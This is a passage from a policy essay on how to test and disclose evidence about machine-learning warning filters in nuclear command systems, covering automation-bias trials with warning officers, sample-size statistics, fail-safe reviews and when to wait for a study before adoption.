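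| AI improves warning | Old and new software run on the same sensor archive and simulated attacks, then tested with crews | Warning commands and an independent test agency | False alarms do not fall unless missed attacks rise, or crews decide no better |

The evidence on tracking submarines will probably stay the most one-sided, because a navy that found it could track a rival's submarines would have a strong reason to hide the result. Published trials may therefore make tracking look harder than it is.

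### A trial of warning officers

The second claim is the easiest to test properly. Participants would use a simulated warning display with separate satellite and radar feeds and decide whether each alert indicated an attack. The filter could be a replica, like the targeting system in *Black Box Warfare*, so the trial would not need secret software.

The best participants would be serving or recently retired warning officers, and the next best would be officers who had just finished the training course. Finding enough of them would be hard, especially for a trial that would take several days. Kahn and colleagues report that 236 of the 529 cadets emailed for the West Point experiment completed a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

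The researchers would randomly assign officers to three groups. The first would have no aid, the second would have a simple program that reports an attack when readings cross a fixed threshold, and the third would have a machine-learning filter that gives an assessment and a confidence level. Both aids should be equally accurate and make the same planted errors, or officers would have good reason to trust one more than the other. If both aids made officers accept more false alarms, and by the same amount, the cause would be automation in general.

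Each participant might handle 60 alerts, six of them simulated attacks. The aids would be right about nearly all 60 alerts. Near the end, participants would face a test alert in which the aid reports an attack but the radar feed shows nothing. The researchers would draw this alert from a pool of 20, so that the result did not depend on one odd case. On another occasion, the aid would fail to report a simulated attack, so that the researchers could see whether officers noticed it themselves.

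In these trials, the aids' errors have to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an aid failed every few minutes, officers would learn to distrust it, and the trial would underestimate automation bias.

Participants should also be randomly assigned either three or eight minutes for each alert. Separately, a random half should record their own reading of the sensors before seeing the aid's assessment, which would test a simple safeguard.

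Crews would then repeat the trial, because real officers confer. The trial should avoid the fixed order used in a workshop that Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*. Groups there played a nuclear crisis three times, first without disruptive technologies, then with them, and finally with added warnings about bias, so any change between rounds could have come from practice. The workshop did suggest the hypothesis that groups embrace AI when its output matches their views and dismiss it when it doesn't.

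### Which outcome to measure

Before they begin, the researchers should register the main outcome as the share of participants in each group who report the test alert as an attack. This measures automation bias, but a filter that causes automation bias can still reduce the number of false alarms that officers accept.

Suppose officers without the filter confirm 10 percent of false alerts. With the filter, they confirm 20 percent when it wrongly reports an attack, but only 2 percent when it correctly reports none. If the filter is wrong about one false alert in ten, they confirm 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 percent overall. In this example, officers would confirm more false alerts with the filter than without it only if it were wrong about more than 44 percent of them. The trial should report both the confirmation rate when the filter is wrong and the overall rate, and estimate the overall rate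 using the filter's error rate on real sensor data.

The study should also report how many simulated attacks officers miss. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) is a useful model because it measured the true and false positive rates of 28 people at different workloads. A standard way to combine these rates is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of attacks detected, *F* is the share of false alerts confirmed, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

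If officers without an aid detect 80 percent of attacks and confirm 10 percent of false alerts, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. If officers with the filter detect 90 percent and confirm 20 percent, *d′* is still 2.12 (1.28 + 0.84), so the filter has made them more willing to report an attack without making them better at telling attacks from false alerts.

### How many participants it takes

Suppose the trial has to detect a rise in wrongly confirmed attacks from 10 to 20 percent, with 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent threshold. The number needed in each group is approximately

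*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.2, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. A slightly more exact formula gives 199, so the trial needs about 200 independent participants in each group and 600 in all. If crews of four decide together, each crew counts as one participant, and the trial needs 2,400 people.

No warning service is likely to release that many crews. Giving each crew several test alerts would help, but one crew's answers tend to resemble each other. If each crew faces *m* test alerts and the correlation between its answers is *ρ*, the number of crews needed is 196 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*. With five test alerts and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 71 crews in each group. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of test alerts could not reduce the number below about 39. Every extra planted error would also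 make officers warier of the filter.

Ruling out an effect takes more participants than detecting a large one. If 10 percent of participants in both groups confirmed the test alert, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points with 200 in each group. That result would exclude a doubling of the confirmation rate but not a five-point rise. To have an 80 percent chance of excluding a five-point rise, the trial would need about 565 participants in each group. Detecting a ten-point difference in the filter's effect between the two time limits would take about four times as many participants as detecting a ten-point effect overall.

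### What happens after months of use

A few days of testing cannot show how officers behave once they are used to the filter. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing the advice for the first time from the effect of growing used to it. Together, these make up the total effect of using the tool throughout. Suppose the filter at first lowers the rate of wrongly confirmed attacks by four percentage points, but after three months familiarity raises it by seven. The total effect is a three-point increase, yet the results of a one-day study would have supported using the filter.

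They also define a "skilling effect", measured by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. This would test the worry that officers lose the ability to judge alerts themselves. In their proposed design, some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. A warning command could run such a study during a year of its regular training sessions.

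Even a year-long trial would leave questions open. Participants would know that no missiles were coming and that researchers were watching. The simulated attacks would be based on engineers' guesses about a mass attack, and a clever adversary might attack differently. The results would apply to officers with that country's training and procedures. They would not show how a president treats a warning that has passed through several offices, or how a rival reacts to learning about the filter.

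### Records that only governments hold

Some evidence has to come from systems in service. The most useful would be test results that report both false alarms and missed attacks, along with the old software's figures on the same data. Incident records would be the next most useful, and governments have to start keeping them before they need them. The Federation of American Scientists includes incident reporting among its policy options, as well as a dedicated testing regime that covers how people and AI perform together.

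Logs of accepted and overridden advice are useful only if someone later establishes whether the advice was right. Suppose a filter makes 1,000 assessments, 20 of them wrong, and officers accept 980. That 98 percent acceptance rate could mean that the officers caught all 20 errors, or that they accepted every error and overrode 20 correct assessments.

Governments could also declassify records of alarms on a fixed schedule, perhaps ten years after the event, instead of waiting for historians to request them. This would provide cases from digital systems newer than those of 1980. It would also reduce the bias towards dramatic incidents if the releases included routine ones.

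Some of this could go through existing channels in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter already requires officials to assess the safety and reliability of the nuclear command and control system every even-numbered year, and Congress could ask them to include results for AI. A Pentagon steering committee on AI must also report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it is a less promising channel. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget and that it might meet only three or four times before the deadline.

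### What fail-safe reviews have disclosed

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive checks of a country's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Former officials from many countries, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief, backed the idea in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). They point out that a state can strengthen its own safeguards without negotiation, a treaty or verification.

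*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, one in 1990–92 and another that Congress mandated in its defence act for 2022. Both gave semi-independent reviewers from outside the nuclear enterprise access to classified information.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee that conducted the first review heard outside experts, used red teams (people assigned to attack a design or argument) and took account of dissenting views. The Pentagon removed large parts of the committee's report before releasing it, but outsiders can still trace one result. The committee examined coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. Official documents from 1994 and 1995 mentioned plans to add them to missile submarines, and according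 to secondary sources the work was finished in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices to destroy a missile after launch, but the public record does not show what became of them.

Less is public about the second review. *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says the review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning systems. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* page gave summer 2024 as the expected publication date. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. NTI is probably the better source because it worked with Congress on the mandate. No public version appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examined machine learning.

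A new review would need different methods as well as a wider scope. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Unlike a coded lock, which inspectors can physically examine, a filter can behave differently when its data changes or it is updated, so reviewers would need to test it with crews and repeat the tests after major changes.

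### Checking a result without seeing the secrets

Outsiders can never fully check a secret test, but a government can make it much harder to present a bad result as a good one. Before the test, it could give congressional auditors the test plan, including the main outcome and the result that would count as failure. Reviewers with security clearances who do not work for the command or the contractor could then check whether the testers followed it. They should be free to publish their names, what they were allowed to see and any disagreements. An American panel on warhead safety set a useful precedent in 1990 by publicly recommending red teams that could take unresolved disputes up to the secretaries of defence and energy.

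A government can usually publish a study's method even when the data are secret. It could report the number of crews, how it assigned them, how many errors it planted and how it analysed the answers, without describing any sensors. Other researchers could then find flaws in the design or repeat the study with a replica of the system.

Aggregate figures can also be informative, like the American counts of missile warning conferences. For a new filter, a government could publish the ratio of its false alarms to those of the old software, along with how many planted errors crews faced and how many they caught. If crews caught all of 300 independent errors, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of missing a similar one below about 1 percent. Showing that the chance was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such errors without a miss.

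Other countries could disclose more without copying the American system. Berghofer notes that France's defence code sets out who is responsible for controlling its nuclear forces, and that officials report to parliament on these arrangements. Britain has a group that audits the vulnerability of its deterrent, but the group's work is largely secret. As a modest first step, both governments could describe how such bodies test AI.

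### Would disclosure help an adversary?

A rival that knew which flight paths a filter tends to miss could plan an attack around them, so governments have good reason to keep thresholds, training data and detailed results on missed attacks secret.

The case for secrecy is weaker for research on officers, because a trial with a replica filter and invented alerts contains no operational data. The trial might reveal that crews are easy to fool, but a rival has little reason to convince a nuclear-armed state that it is under attack. A third party that wanted to start a war might have a reason, which is an argument for publishing the result after the command has changed its training. Total secrecy also has risks, because rivals may assume the worst about a system and a legislature may pay for one that does not work.

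### Would the results be out of date?

Results about the software probably would be, but the trial would mainly measure how officers respond to it, which should change more slowly.

A permanent test facility would make studies faster to repeat. Its staff could keep the same alerts, procedures and trained crews, and replace only the filter. Commands also certify nuclear equipment before using it, so they could require a new test before each major update. Rautenbach similarly wants regular policy reassessments to take new findings into account. Old results would still be a poor guide to a very different kind of tool, such as an assistant that argues with an officer who disagrees.

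### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Paul Scharre argued for precaution in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). He said that a system with no nuclear war in its training data could appear reliable in peacetime, earn officers' trust and then fail in a crisis, with irreversible results.

Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist, argued by contrast for allowing AI almost everywhere in NC3 except in launching weapons without human supervision. She said that faster analysis would leave leaders more time to think. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also lists better confidence in warnings as an opportunity.

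Scharre is right that a good peacetime record is weak evidence about a crisis. He also said that nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures", but the existing systems do not meet that standard either. If a filter would catch a false alarm that today's software and officers would miss, rejecting the filter also carries a risk of nuclear war. Mineiro's argument has a gap too, because faster analysis doesn't help if the assessment is wrong.

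A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait for a study. Suppose a filter would serve for 20 years. It cuts the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by 30 percent if it works, but doubles that risk if it misleads officers. Officials put the chance that it works at *p*, and a two-year study would tell them for certain whether it does.

Installing the filter now changes the total risk, measured in years of today's risk, by 20 × [(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p*]. Studying it first, and installing it only if it works, changes the total by 18 × (−0.3*p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.97, so officials should install it at once only if they are more than 97 percent sure that it works. If the study took ten years, that threshold would fall to 87 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that officials would never remove a bad filter, but it still shows that the case for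 precaution depends on somebody running the study quickly. A filter with *p* = 0.9 would reduce the expected risk even without a study, so rejecting it without ever testing it would be worse than installing it.

Officials can also collect evidence while they wait by running a filter on live data and having engineers record its assessments without showing them to officers. At the rate of NORAD's low-level conferences in 1979 and early 1980, a year-long trial would cover about 98 ambiguous cases. If the filter raised no false alarms in them, its false-alarm rate in such cases would probably be below about 3 percent. The trial would not show how officers respond to the filter, so crews would still need to use it in exercises.

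Until then, the evidence a government demands should depend on the harm a tool could cause if it failed. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and preventing those tools from spreading into more sensitive decisions. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, calls for thresholds for integration and expects the most benefit from narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. A reasonable threshold for a warning filter would require a successful trial with crews, separate sensor feeds that officers can still see, and an approval that expires unless the command repeats the trial.
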